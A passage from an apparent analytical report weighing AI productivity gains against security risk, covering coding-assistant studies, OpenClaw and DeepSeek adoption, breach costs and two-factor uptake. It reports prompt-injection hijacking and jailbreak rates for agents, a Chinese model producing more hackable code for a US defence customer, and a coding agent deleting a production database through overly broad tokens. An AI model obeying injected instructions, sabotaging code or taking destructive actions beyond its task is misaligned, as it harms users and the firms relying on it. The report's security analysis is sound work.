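| Measured security (out of 5) | 1.81 | 2.07 | 2.26 |
| Developers' own rating of security (out of 7) | 5.23 | 5.41 | 5.48 |
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| Open to forged requests from other websites | 96% | 93% | 96% |

The three groups' overall security scores did not differ to a statistically significant degree, though the paid version came close to a significant improvement over no AI. Experienced programmers wrote more secure code. Developers in all three groups rated their work far too highly, so their overconfidence didn't depend on having an AI.

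Many of the participants probably did not know what to look for. Nearly every program was open to forged requests, in which another website tricks a logged-in user's browser into acting on the user's behalf. Only four participants mentioned protecting against this, and nobody described it as a difficulty. By contrast, 19 mentioned protecting against SQL injection, a well-known attack on databases, and far fewer programs were open to it.

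*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found similar overconfidence among 44 professional developers. Each developer did one task with GitHub Copilot, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, and another without AI. None produced a fully secure solution, although they knew the researchers would judge security. Developers recognised that their code was insecure in only 11 of 88 self-assessments, 3 with Copilot and 8 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

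On the harder task, Copilot raised the share of developers who produced a working program from 45% to 91% and cut the average time from 62 minutes to 23. It had no significant effect on security, so developers in this experiment had no measurable trade-off to notice. If the same were true of current tools, someone who wrote insecure code with AI would not be giving up security, because their own code would have been about as insecure.

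The developers could still have made their code more secure with little effort. Mousavi and colleagues went back to 38 of the chat sessions and asked Copilot to improve the code according to security best practices. It corrected 13 of 14 cases of an outdated or unspecified encryption standard, though it left several other kinds of flaw in place. Only two of the 44 developers had deliberately raised security with Copilot. It is more likely that the others thought the code was already secure, or did not think to ask, than that they gave up security to save effort, since the request takes only one sentence.

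### Inattention as a choice

Inattention and missing information can explain most of the dangerous approvals in these experiments, except in Yan's. They are much weaker explanations for turning on bypass mode, which is usually deliberate. None of these experiments tested that decision, so they can't show how many people who make it understand the risk.

Inattention can be a choice. The developer who had three hours to deliver some work decided not to read anything. On any single prompt, this developer would look the same as someone who meant to read it but was too tired. Under the p × L × s rule, Anthropic's testers had little reason to read carefully, because they would lose nothing if they approved something dangerous.

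Researchers could separate these cases by paying half the testers $20 for refusing the dangerous command and charging them a little for refusing harmless ones. If refusals of the dangerous command rose from 14% to 80%, that would suggest people can notice danger but don't normally find it worth the effort. Making them bear more of the loss might then work. If refusals rose only to 20%, most people would be unable to spot dangerous commands when prompted, and neither incentives nor stronger warnings would help much.

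A tester who missed a dangerous command might have approved it even if they had noticed the danger, to avoid holding up the work. Researchers could check this by showing each tester the command afterwards, explaining what it does, and asking whether they would let it run on their own computer. Testers who said yes would be accepting the risk, even though they had overlooked it the first time.

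## Adoption of AI models and agents after public security warnings

OpenClaw, a free personal AI agent, had about 180,000 stars on GitHub in late February 2026, before most of the official warnings about it, and more than 360,000 by May. A star is a bookmark any GitHub member can add with one click, so the count measures interest rather than use. But if only one in 50 of the later stars came from someone who installed the agent, about 3,600 people did so while security agencies were publicly calling it risky.

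OpenClaw appeared in November 2025, at first under other names. It runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) explains that it can read and change files, run shell commands, write and run its own programs, and install extensions from an online marketplace. In early versions, clicking one malicious link could give an attacker control of the whole computer. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 100 recorded vulnerabilities since the release, 46 of them of high or critical severity. In February, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious "skills", the add-ons that give an agent new abilities.

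### The warnings and what followed them

Snyk, a security firm, wrote soon after the release that giving the agent this much access was "one prompt injection away from disaster". The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026), dated 4 February, covered a flaw that researchers had found the week before. The main official warnings came in March. China's computer emergency agency issued an alert about weak default settings on 10 March (Liao and Chen, 2026, *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw*). Three days later, a centre under the Ministry of Public Security warned that a fast-growing number of installations were open to the public internet (Zhao, 2026, *China's cybersecurity agency issues warning on AI agent OpenClaw*). The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026), published on 28 May, acknowledged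 "real productivity benefits" alongside serious risks.

OpenClaw gained about 60,000 stars a month from its release until 23 February, when *Governments Are Watching* (2026), published by an unofficial fan site, put the total at 180,000. Growth was slightly faster from then until May. It then dropped to a few thousand stars a month, and the total was only a little above 370,000 by August.

The warnings did not visibly slow the growth in GitHub stars in the spring. The later slowdown does not prove that they eventually worked, because by then most GitHub members who might star an agent had probably done so. People who uninstall a program rarely remove their star, so the total number of stars would have kept rising even if half of all users had quit on the day of the Chinese alert.

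Agencies also tend to warn about products that are already spreading fast, which can hide a warning's effect. If an agent is gaining 60,000 users a month and a warning deters a third of the people who would have joined, the agent still gains 40,000 a month.

ForkLog, citing Bloomberg, reports that Chinese authorities told government bodies and state enterprises in March not to install OpenClaw on work devices, while startups could get free housing and computing power. Comparing later use in the two groups would be more informative than a worldwide total, although it would measure the effect of an order and a subsidy more than the effect of a warning.

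People who keep using a tool after a security warning may still have acted on the warning. The one-click flaw affected earlier versions, so users who updated were no longer exposed to it. Updating does much less to protect them from prompt injection or weak defaults. For example, OpenClaw 2.0, released in August, included a new sandbox for untrusted code, but it was off by default, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026).

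### How OpenClaw users describe the risk

*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines what people wrote about OpenClaw on Reddit between 31 January and 26 April 2026, a period that includes the March warnings. The study used a language model to classify 73,093 posts written by people who had used the agent or tried to, according to what mattered to the writer and whether the writer got it.

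Judging from the published percentages, about 7,200 posts (one in ten) were mainly about what the agent could access and who controlled that access. More than twice as many were about cost. This doesn't show that users cared more about money than about security, since a user can restrict an agent once and never mention it again but will keep getting bills for using it.

When users did write about risk, they mostly described access they had granted rather than damage they had suffered. They generally decided how much access to grant when they installed the agent. One ran it on a rented server so that it could not reach personal files. Another counted 14 known vulnerabilities, noted that the default settings left the control panel open to anyone who found the computer's internet address, and listed four protections to add. But other users kept giving the agent more access, including one who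 was arranging a phone number and a debit card for it.

Ma and colleagues can't say how common each approach was, because they based these descriptions on a close reading of 240 posts, 40 of which were about access. They analysed only posts, so they could not check whether the users who widened the agent's access had heard the warnings. People who read a warning and stayed away would not appear in the data.

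The user with the rented server was following official advice, whether or not they had read it. China Daily's *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* describes Chinese guidelines from March that tell individuals to install OpenClaw only on a dedicated device, a virtual machine or an isolated container, and to keep sensitive personal data out of it. These precautions make the agent safer to use but much less capable, since it can't, for example, sort a user's email without access to it.

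Users could also switch to a more secure agent. Pirch and colleagues compared OpenClaw with three relatives: IronClaw, whose makers put security first; Nanobot, which keeps its code small; and NemoClaw, from the chip company Nvidia, which runs an agent inside a protected environment. Security-focused agents typically have fewer features and tighter restrictions. Yet all four agents mixed trusted instructions and untrusted material in one stream of text, and enforced file access limits at the same privilege level as the part that handles incoming messages. Users who gave up features for a safer agent may have gained less security than they expected, especially since running these agents securely took detailed knowledge and careful configuration.

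That is a lot to ask of OpenClaw's newer users. Zheng and colleagues say that a growing share of users are students, office workers and others with no technical background, though they give no figures. Such a user may know that experts consider OpenClaw risky but be unable to name anything that could go wrong.

### DeepSeek as an app and as a download

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, offers its models through a hosted service (an app and a website) and as open weights. The early bans mostly concerned the hosted service. In January and February 2025, Italy's data protection authority moved to block the app over its handling of personal data, and Australia banned DeepSeek's products from government devices.

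The most detailed official warning about the models themselves is *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September 2025 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's NIST. It compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones. In simulated tasks, agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to be hijacked by prompt injection than agents running on leading US models. Some hijacked agents sent out login details or ran malware. The same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak (a trick for getting around a model's refusals), compared with 8% for the US models. Hijacking endangers the person running the agent, while jailbreaking mostly endangers other people, because the user is the one making the harmful request.

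By CAISI's figures, people who chose DeepSeek got nothing in return for the extra risk. The best US model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark, and one US model matched DeepSeek's performance at 35% lower cost. The comparison included an American open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss. The results call for some caution because the government had told CAISI to assess "adversary" AI, and the Commerce Secretary presented them as proof that "American AI dominates". But only a very large bias could account for a twelvefold difference.

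CAISI also reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% (about elevenfold) since January 2025. That rise came before CAISI's evaluation, so it isn't evidence of how users responded to it. Downloads also kept rising through the bans of early 2025, but those bans applied mainly to the app and to government staff, who were probably not the people downloading weights.

As an app, DeepSeek has remained marginal in the United States. In Zou's survey of AI users in June 2026, only 0.6% had it as their main assistant. This might suggest that Americans listened to the warnings, but Perplexity, an American service, had almost the same figures:

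| | Had heard of it | Used it in the past month | Main assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 44.5% | 9.7% | 0.6% |
| Perplexity | 46.8% | 10.1% | 0.5% |

So DeepSeek was about as popular as Perplexity, a lesser-known assistant with no Chinese owner. The warnings may still have deterred some users, if DeepSeek would otherwise have been more popular than Perplexity. The survey also doesn't count people who use DeepSeek's models through other companies' products, some without knowing it.

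### Security flaws and national origin

Warnings about Chinese models often combine several concerns, and running a model on your own servers addresses only some of them. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that two US House committees, although alarmed about these models, accept that running them in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China. But running a model locally doesn't change how it behaves. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) describes a test in which Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder wrote code that was 19% more likely to be hackable when the customer was a US defence contractor. If 20 in every 100 programs would otherwise have been hackable, that makes about 24, a difference a firm could easily miss.

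Other warnings concern alleged copying rather than users' security. In September 2026, three US agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of extracting knowledge from American models on a huge scale, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The alleged copying does not make a firm's own files less safe, though the firm might refuse to use these companies' models on principle.

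| Concern | About a flaw or about origin? | If a firm runs the model itself |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations go to a company in China | Origin | Mostly disappears |
| Agents obey hidden instructions | Flaw | Remains |
| Code is weaker for American customers | Both | Remains |
| The developer copied US models | Origin | Remains, but is not a risk to the user's data |

A model's national origin is also becoming a less reliable guide to its security flaws. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found that none of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks took over GLM-5.2, a newer Chinese open-weight model. Against attacks that an automated system tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones. CAISI tested downloaded weights on its own machines and cautions that the hosted version might behave differently.

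GLM-5.2 was probably both the most secure and the most capable open-weight model at its release, so buyers choosing only among open-weight models didn't have to trade security for capability. Buyers willing to use a closed American model could get more of both, at a higher price. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, compared with 61% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

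Official and academic judgements of Chinese models can seem to conflict, which may also be because they use different comparisons. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) says that these models, especially the open-weight ones, seem to have caught up with or passed their global counterparts. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, the strongest Chinese model of November 2025, still lagged behind the leading US models, most of which are closed. The gap has since narrowed. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to be six months behind in cybersecurity. This progress makes them more useful to attackers, but it doesn't make a company that uses one for customer service easier to attack.

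### Firms that chose Chinese models

Airbnb is the best-documented case of a company that kept using a model after officials warned it directly. In October 2025 its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company favoured Alibaba's Qwen over ChatGPT for its customer service chatbot because Qwen was "fast and cheap" (The Wire China, *Cheap and Open Source Chinese AI Models Are Taking Off*, 2025). In April 2026 the two House committees wrote to Airbnb about the security implications of using Qwen. When they published their findings on 20 November, Qwen models were handling about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarising about 250,000 support cases and calls.

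Airbnb knew about the officials' concerns, but it may not have given up much security, because it runs its own customised versions of Chinese models on servers in the United States. A company that moves from a hosted American model to a Chinese model on its own machines stops sending its customers' conversations to an outside AI provider, but accepts some risk that the model will behave badly in ways that are hard to detect. Which option is safer depends on the task, and the Chinese model could well be safer for summarising support calls.

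DoorDash, the food delivery company, went further, telling the committees that it had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it had spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs. It estimated that replacing one of them, embedded in a larger system, could take six months, but that it could drop most of the others almost immediately. Its research lab had said publicly that Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat the Anthropic models it had been using and cost less. Quartz (2026) reports that the lab said the same of a newer Anthropic model, Fable 5. DoorDash therefore had an American model that also improved on its old ones, but it gave lower-level work to Kimi, apparently because of price.

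Anysphere, which makes the popular coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a base model from Moonshot. This became public only when an independent developer worked it out, so until then Cursor's customers had not knowingly chosen to use a Moonshot model. To tell which warnings apply, even careful buyers need something like the "AI bill of materials" that the committees' chairmen have proposed, which would list the models inside a product.

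The committees chose these three companies for their use of Chinese models, so they are not a representative sample. Wider measures do show a lot of adoption. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, counted more than 100,000 modified versions of Qwen on the model-sharing site Hugging Face by March 2026. But that count can include dozens of versions that one hobbyist uploaded and nobody uses, and it might leave out Airbnb's heavy use. Spending figures also understate use, since Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing.

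The committees compare this to Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecoms equipment. In 2012 another House committee warned that their equipment threatened American networks. Carriers, most of them small and rural, kept buying it because it was affordable and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. Because the carriers kept the savings while taxpayers paid for the removal, the purchases are very weak evidence of how much security was worth to anyone who bore the full cost. The comparison is imperfect, because a firm can often replace an AI model much faster than a carrier can replace a network of radio masts. Chinese experts quoted in *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, call the committees' inquiry politically driven and say it will raise costs for American companies and consumers.

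### Organisations that refused a stronger tool

Organisations seem to have been much more cautious than individuals about OpenClaw. In *OpenClaw Enterprise*, a September 2026 post on the project's own blog, Lin (2026) wrote that the deployment of agents like OpenClaw "remains limited" and that most organisations' IT departments ban them by default. Lin was announcing a version meant to solve this problem and so had a reason to emphasise it, but had little reason to invent bans that would make the project look less successful.

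These bans give up capability for security, the opposite of the trade that P17 and Willison made. They may reflect who decides more than what the organisation as a whole would prefer. An IT department that approves an agent gets much of the blame for a breach and little of the time that other departments save. Under the p × L × s rule, it should refuse some tools that would be worth the risk to the firm, just as an employee who bears 1% of the loss should accept some that are not. One OpenClaw user on Reddit, who was considering it for a business, was "afraid to connect it to my company's data and tools". A business owner bears most of the loss and gets most of the gain, so refusals by owners are better evidence that the risk outweighs the benefit.

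It is harder to find out how organisations weigh security against performance when they buy AI models. The committees concluded that cost, customisation and near-frontier performance were driving the adoption of Chinese models. Security would not be on that list, because the committees were asking why firms had adopted the models, which left out firms that tested them and rejected them for security reasons. A survey could fill this gap by asking purchasing teams which AI tool they last rejected, why, and what they use instead.

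### Which adopters made a knowing trade

A public warning helps meet only one of the four conditions for a knowing trade, and only if the adopter heard it. Most of these cases fail to meet at least one of the other three conditions.

| Adopter | Knew of the risk | Had a safer option | Safer option was less capable | Main reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw users who connect their own accounts | Some did | Yes, isolation | Yes | Probably capability |
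| DeepSeek app users in the US | Unknown | Yes | No | Unknown |
| Airbnb | Yes, from April 2026 at the latest | Unclear | Unclear | Speed and price |
| DoorDash | Yes, from July 2026 at the latest | Unclear | Apparently not | Probably price |
| Cursor customers | Not at first | Yes | Unclear | Not a choice of model |
| Rural carriers that bought Huawei | Probably | Yes | Apparently not | Price |

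Airbnb is a borderline case because speed is partly a capability. A chatbot that answers in one second can do more for a waiting guest than one that takes ten. But Chesky mentioned speed and price together, so outsiders can't tell whether Airbnb would still use Qwen if an equally fast American model cost twice as much.

The OpenClaw users most likely to have traded security for capability are those who understood the danger and connected the agent to their email, files or money anyway, since an isolated agent would have done less for them. The posts Ma and colleagues studied show that some users understood the danger and that some widened the agent's access, but not that these were the same people. Researchers could check by following individual users' posts over time, or by asking new users what they had heard about the risks and then recording what they connected. Counts of stars or downloads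 can't separate these users from someone who also adopted OpenClaw after the warnings but rented a server to keep the agent away from their files.

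## Recorded losses and productivity gains

An OpenClaw user who connects the agent to a bank account is making a mistake only if the expected loss exceeds the value of what the agent does for them. Records of losses mostly begin after something has gone wrong, so they are better evidence of how much a breach costs than of how likely one is. Productivity studies measure output fairly well but rarely establish what the extra output is worth.

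### What IBM's breach figures measure

The most quoted loss figures come from IBM, which sells security products and sponsors a yearly study by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. For the *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, Ponemon conducted 3,470 interviews at 600 organisations that had suffered a data breach. Breaches cost an average of $4.74 million at organisations with a lot of shadow AI, $670,000 more than at those with little or none.

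The average for all breaches in the next edition was a record $4.99 million, according to IBM (2026). ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) gives the new figures for shadow AI:

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations studied | 600 | 602 |
| Average cost of a breach | $4.44 million | $4.99 million |
| Organisations reporting an incident that involved shadow AI | 20% | 43% |
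| Average cost of a breach that involved shadow AI | $4.63 million | $5.39 million |

Ponemon recruits different organisations each year, so the rise from 20% to 43% doesn't measure change at any particular firm. Some of the rise may come from firms getting better at recognising shadow AI. In the 2025 edition, 11% were unsure whether they had experienced such an incident.

IBM's $670,000 figure is the difference in breach costs between organisations with more shadow AI and those with less. People often misread it. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows*, for example, describes it as the extra cost of a breach caused by shadow AI instead of approved AI. The 2025 averages allow something closer to that comparison. Breaches involving shadow AI averaged $4.63 million and attacks on an organisation's AI models or applications averaged $4.46 million, a difference of only $170,000.

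The study doesn't show that shadow AI caused the extra $670,000 either. IBM looked at each factor separately, so other differences between firms could explain the gap. For example, breaches cost an average of $5.22 million at organisations with a severe shortage of security staff and $3.65 million at the rest. Suppose, using invented shares, that 70% of the firms with a lot of shadow AI had such a shortage, compared with 27% of the others. The shortage alone would then produce averages of about $4.75 million and $4.07 million, almost exactly what IBM found.

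The sample has other problems, most of which IBM acknowledges. Ponemon chose organisations by judgement, did not test whether those that declined were different, and extrapolated costs from interviews, so margins of error can't be calculated. The study also left out very small and very large breaches, and those it included exposed between 2,960 and 113,620 records. It would not include a case where an employee pasted one client's contract into a chatbot, so $5.39 million is a poor guide to what that employee is risking.

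Every organisation in IBM's study had suffered a breach, which is the biggest limitation for judging whether a risk is worth taking. If 100 of 10,000 firms suffer a breach in a year, and 43% of those breaches involve shadow AI, a firm's yearly chance of such a breach is 0.43%. If 1,000 of them suffer a breach and the share is the same, the chance is 4.3%. IBM would report 43% in both cases. In the p × L × s rule, its figures help to estimate L, the size of the loss, but not p, its probability.

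In the 2025 edition, 45% of organisations said they had raised their prices because of the breach, so some of the cost reached customers. This is some evidence about s, the share of the loss that falls on whoever chose the tool.

### Who bore the loss in two cases

Canale and Soulis recount that in 2023 Samsung discovered some employees had put sensitive source code into a public chatbot, and barred all its staff from using generative AI. The employees presumably hoped to save time, but the company bore the risk that its code would surface elsewhere. The ban also took the tools away from colleagues who had uploaded nothing.

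A loss of that kind is hard to price because code can leak without visible damage. The damage was much more obvious at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted its entire production database in about nine seconds, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had been doing a routine task in a test environment.

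A mistake in the test environment should have done little damage, but TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026) explains that access tokens with broad permissions let the agent reach the live one. The hosting company, Railway, also allowed a single command to erase the data and its backups without confirmation. The startup's founder, Jer Crane, blamed these systems more than the model.

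The disruption lasted 30 hours. PocketOS began rebuilding what it could by hand and later got the data back. The rental companies that used PocketOS also suffered, because the database held months of consumer data that their businesses depended on, as Tom's Hardware (2026) reports. They had chosen PocketOS, but they had no say in whether it used a coding agent or what that agent could access.

PocketOS is a doubtful example of someone knowingly accepting a large risk, because running an agent in a test environment is normally a precaution. The broad token made the possible loss far larger than one would expect from the task. A user who doesn't know what a token permits can't estimate L, even if they understand that agents make mistakes.

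### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic has published data closer to a rate of harm. In May and June 2026, it had a model grade Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, using two scales from 0 to 10. The first measured the severity of any harm, with 0 for a reversible action in the user's own workspace, 7 for damage such as deleting rows from a production database, and 10 for irreversible harm to a whole company. The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

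Anthropic found that 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval involved harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. Manual approval also had a higher rate of such harm at every other severity level tested.

These percentages are not rates for all sessions. If the safety systems flag one session in 100, then 6.3% of flagged sessions is about six in every 10,000 sessions, plus whatever harm the systems missed. The comparison between the two modes could even reverse if the systems flag auto mode sessions more often, as in this invented example:

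| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 (6.3%) | 72 (2.4%) |
| Share of all sessions | 0.063% | 0.072% |

Auto mode is worse overall if its sessions are more than about 2.6 times as likely to be flagged. Anthropic did not publish how often it flagged sessions in each mode. The rates could plausibly differ, because auto mode lets the agent work longer, which gives it more chances to do something suspicious. Users also chose auto mode themselves at that time, and those who did may have differed from other users in skill or in the work they gave the agent.

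The result fits Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, in which the automated check caught far more than human testers did. Auto mode is therefore probably safer than typical manual approval, but the comparison of flagged sessions did not include a separate figure for bypass mode.

Another test that Anthropic commissioned does cover bypass mode, though only for prompt injection. Trajectory Labs, an outside company, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. In bypass mode, an average of 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. In Codex's equivalent, Full Access mode, 19.03% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If an agent faced 20 such attacks, each independent of the others, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 2% for Anthropic's models and 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

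Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and the test left out safeguards built into the two companies' own browser extensions. Still, the result suggests that the risk of turning off prompts depends heavily on the model. The test isn't enough to estimate p, because nobody knows how many attacks a typical agent faces.

### What coding agents add to output

The strongest recent evidence of a gain comes from Microsoft, which gave many of its engineers access to Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI in early 2026. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) counted merged pull requests, which are code changes a team has accepted into a shared project. It used the records of engineers who adopted neither tool to estimate how many changes the adopters would have merged without one.

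Adopters merged 24% more changes than this estimate, with a plausible range of 14.5% to 33.7%. The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, but the drop is small enough to be chance. These engineers had already had AI help in their code editors for several years, so the 24% is in addition to any gain from those older tools.

The engineers chose whether to adopt the tools, which could bias the result. Murphy-Hill and colleagues checked for this by analyzing the data as if adoption had happened in October 2025, and found no gain. This makes it less likely that adopters' productivity was already growing faster than other engineers', but some adopters could still have started busier projects in January.

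Engineers merged 15% more changes in weeks when they used the tools on three days than in their own weeks without them, and 50% more when they used them on five or more days. Comparing each engineer's weeks with one another rules out fixed differences between people as the explanation, but engineers may use an agent most in weeks when the work suits it.

The value of the extra changes is harder to judge. Some engineers said the tools let them do work they would otherwise have skipped, such as splitting up a huge test project, but such work is often less valuable than what people did anyway. Lighter review could also raise the number of changes, and Salerno and colleagues cite research in which changes co-written by AI were merged faster and received fewer comments. Microsoft also has an interest in the result, since it owns GitHub, which makes Copilot CLI, and the study's estimated gain from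 Copilot CLI was about twice that from Claude Code.

Other evidence on output is less encouraging. CircleCI, which runs automated builds and tests for software teams, analysed 28 million workflows. O'Reilly reports that activity rose by 59%, but activity on the main branch, the version of the code that teams release from, fell by 7% for the median team. A few very active teams may account for much of the overall rise. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026), a review of the research, found 187 different measures of productivity or related outcomes, of which a typical study used five. It concluded that AI assistants can help, but that the evidence doesn't support a simple answer for every setting.

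These studies measure the gain from having a tool, but judging users' choices requires knowing how much more they gain by turning off its protections. Microsoft's engineers might have achieved most of their 24% gain with every permission prompt switched on. Anthropic's figures come a little closer to measuring the additional gain. It says that auto mode users on its business plans ship about 25% more pull requests. But keen users may be more likely to adopt auto mode, and auto mode still checks what the agent does. No comparable figure exists for bypass mode.

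### How well users judge the gain

Users can also be wrong about how much a tool helps them. The best-known example is an early 2025 trial by METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities. According to Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, the trial involved 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%. Yet the developers' estimates of AI's effect on task time were too optimistic by about 40 percentage points on average, so they typically believed it was speeding them up.

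The 19% slowdown is out of date because the trial used older tools such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools from August 2025, ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less. Neither result ruled out a small slowdown, but METR thinks the real saving was probably larger, because many developers refused to take part rather than do half their tasks without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI.

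These refusals show that the developers believed AI was worth a lot to them, since they were turning down $50 an hour for work on projects they chose themselves. METR had paid $150 an hour in the first trial, so the lower rate probably explains some of the refusals. The first trial had also already shown how unreliable developers' beliefs about AI's value to them can be.

People's estimates have since become much higher. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI had tripled their speed and multiplied the value of their work by between 1.4 and 2, depending on the wording of the question. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain. It could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both were overstating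 their gains.

People who overestimate a tool's productivity gain accept too much risk even if they judge the danger correctly. A developer who thinks an agent saves ten hours a month when it saves two will tolerate five times as much expected loss as they should.

### Putting one gain against one loss

Microsoft's 24% and IBM's $5.39 million can illustrate the rule. Suppose a firm has 100 engineers who cost $150,000 each, and that 24% more merged changes are worth 24% of that payroll, or $3.6 million a year before the cost of the tools. IBM counts only what a breach costs the organisation itself, so the firm's share of the loss, s, starts at 1. The gain then exceeds p × L × s if the firm expects fewer than 0.67 breaches a year, or about one every 18 months.

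Few firms would expect breaches that often, so the agent looks like an easy choice. The answer changes a great deal under other assumptions:

| Change to the assumptions | Yearly gain | Firm's loss per breach | Break-even point: one breach every |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.6 million | $5.39 million | 1.5 years |
| High end of Microsoft's range (33.7%) | $5.06 million | $5.39 million | 1.1 years |
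| Low end of Microsoft's range (14.5%) | $2.18 million | $5.39 million | 2.5 years |
| Extra changes are worth half as much | $1.8 million | $5.39 million | 3 years |
| Firm passes half the loss on to customers | $3.6 million | $2.7 million | 9 months |
| A safer tool would give 80% of the gain | $0.72 million | $5.39 million | 7.5 years |
| Low end, half the value and a safer tool | $0.22 million | $5.39 million | 25 years |

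The two figures are also hard to compare. Microsoft's engineers were using approved coding agents, while IBM's average covers unapproved AI of every kind across 17 industries. A breach caused by a coding agent could cost far more or far less than that average.

A safer tool that provides 80% of the gain moves the break-even point by a factor of five, more than any other single change in the table. The statistical uncertainty in Microsoft's result moves it by a factor of about two. The 80% is a guess, and the percentage matters even more for a firm choosing between bypass mode and auto mode. If auto mode provides 99% of the gain, bypass mode adds only $36,000 a year, and the firm would lose money by choosing bypass mode if it caused even one extra $5.39 million breach in 150 years.

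## Opt-in, default and mandatory security settings compared

A developer may never switch from bypass mode to auto mode, even if the change would barely slow them down. An opt-in protection stays off until the user turns it on. A default applies unless the user changes it, and users can avoid a mandatory protection only by giving up the product. Several large technology companies have moved a protection from one of these arrangements to another and published the results. Most of their figures concern two-step login (two-factor authentication).

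### Two-step login at Google, GitHub and Facebook

Few people used two-factor authentication while it was optional. Less than 10% of Google users had turned it on, according to CyberScoop's *Less than 10 percent of Google users turn on two-factor authentication*. GitHub's *Software security starts with the developer* reported that about 16.5% of active GitHub users had it on in May 2022. Engadget's *Facebook will force users at risk of being hacked to enable two-factor* reported 4% for Facebook's monthly users.

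| Service | While optional | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Under 10% of active accounts (January 2018) | 70% of users (November 2024), after automatic enrolment of many accounts |
| GitHub | About 16.5% of active users (May 2022) | Nearly 95% of the contributors it required to use it (April 2024) |
| Facebook | 4% of monthly users (2021) | Over 90% of the high-risk users it required to use it, within a month |

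The table makes the changes look more effective than they were, because the two columns mostly describe different people.

Google began turning on two-step login for users in 2021. Google's *Making sign-in safer and more convenient* announced a plan to enrol 150 million more people by the end of that year, and Kim (2022), in *Making you safer with 2SV*, reported in February 2022 that it had done so. Google has billions of users, so 150 million is at most about 7.5% of them. The 70% figure comes from Upadhyay (2024), in *Mandatory MFA is coming to Google Cloud*. Automatic enrolment continued after February 2022 and may explain most of the rise, but neither Kim nor Upadhyay reports how many people were enrolled in total or how many switched it off again. Google had also made the second step easier by letting users tap their phone.

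Kim also reports that the number of compromised accounts fell by half among the people Google enrolled in two-step login and the 2 million YouTube creators required to use it. This is the only figure from the three companies that measures harm instead of uptake. There was no comparison group, so any general fall in password theft would have contributed to the drop.

In March 2023, GitHub began requiring two-step login, starting with the people whose accounts could do the most damage. GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024) reports that nearly 95% of the contributors who received the requirement that year complied. Among all active contributors, use of two-step login rose by 54% in relative terms. From a starting point of 16.5%, that would bring the total to only about 25%, though the true total may be higher because GitHub does not give the share for March 2023. Even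 so, the mandate seems not to have changed how most GitHub users log in.

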